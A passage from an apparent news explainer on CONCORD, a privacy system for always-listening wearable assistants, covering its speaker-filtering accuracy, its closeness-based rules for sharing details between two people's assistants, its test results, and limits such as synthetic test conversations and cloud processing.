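The decision depends on how sensitive the information is and how close the two people seem to be. The software estimates closeness from the way they talk, treating titles and formal phrasing as signs of distance and words such as "babe" as signs of intimacy. A colleague's assistant would need Alice's approval even for harmless details and would get nothing sensitive. The software also blocks any request for bank credentials or government IDs unless the two people are intimate.

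Srivastava and colleagues tested the voice filter on sound from 232 YouTube videos. It wrongly accepted 0.8 per cent of other people's speech and missed about 12 per cent of the owner's. They deliberately made it strict, preferring to lose some of the owner's words. They also report that the filter caught 99.2 per cent of the owner's speech, which can't be right if it missed 12 per cent. That figure is probably the share of other people's speech it rejected.

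Over Cox's hour in the café, the filter would differ greatly from Siri Recap. It checks two seconds of sound every 1.5 seconds, or 2,400 times an hour. If other people talked without a pause and the wearer stayed silent, it would wrongly accept about 19 of those checks, at most 38 seconds of scattered fragments. Errors would probably be more common with voices like the wearer's, such as a sibling's.

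The remaining steps did well in the researchers' tests. CONCORD found 91.4 per cent of the missing details, compared with about 46 per cent for a language model without its rules. It withheld information in 97 per cent of the cases where it should have, and shared it in 86 per cent of the cases where sharing was appropriate. A rival method scored 94 per cent on withholding but only 12 per cent on sharing.

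These tests used about 5,700 conversations written by a language model, with the missing details planted in them. People in real conversations interrupt each other, change the subject and leave gaps that no rule covers. Every conversation had two speakers, and the researchers say that groups would be harder. They have also not worked out how one person's assistant would find and connect to another's. The reasoning steps ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model on remote servers, so the wearer's half of the conversation would leave the phone.

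CONCORD's rules also let the assistant reveal even highly sensitive information to an intimate partner without asking its owner, once the software has put the two people in its closest category. In Cox's test, the most sensitive material came from a partner. Someone with a controlling partner might need more protection at home than at work. Letting users set their own limits would help, and the researchers mention user-defined permissions.

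The scheme works best if both people have a compatible assistant, which makes it a poor product today. But that dependence helps bystanders, because a stranger in a café who has no assistant, or whose assistant refuses to answer, leaves a gap in the wearer's notes.
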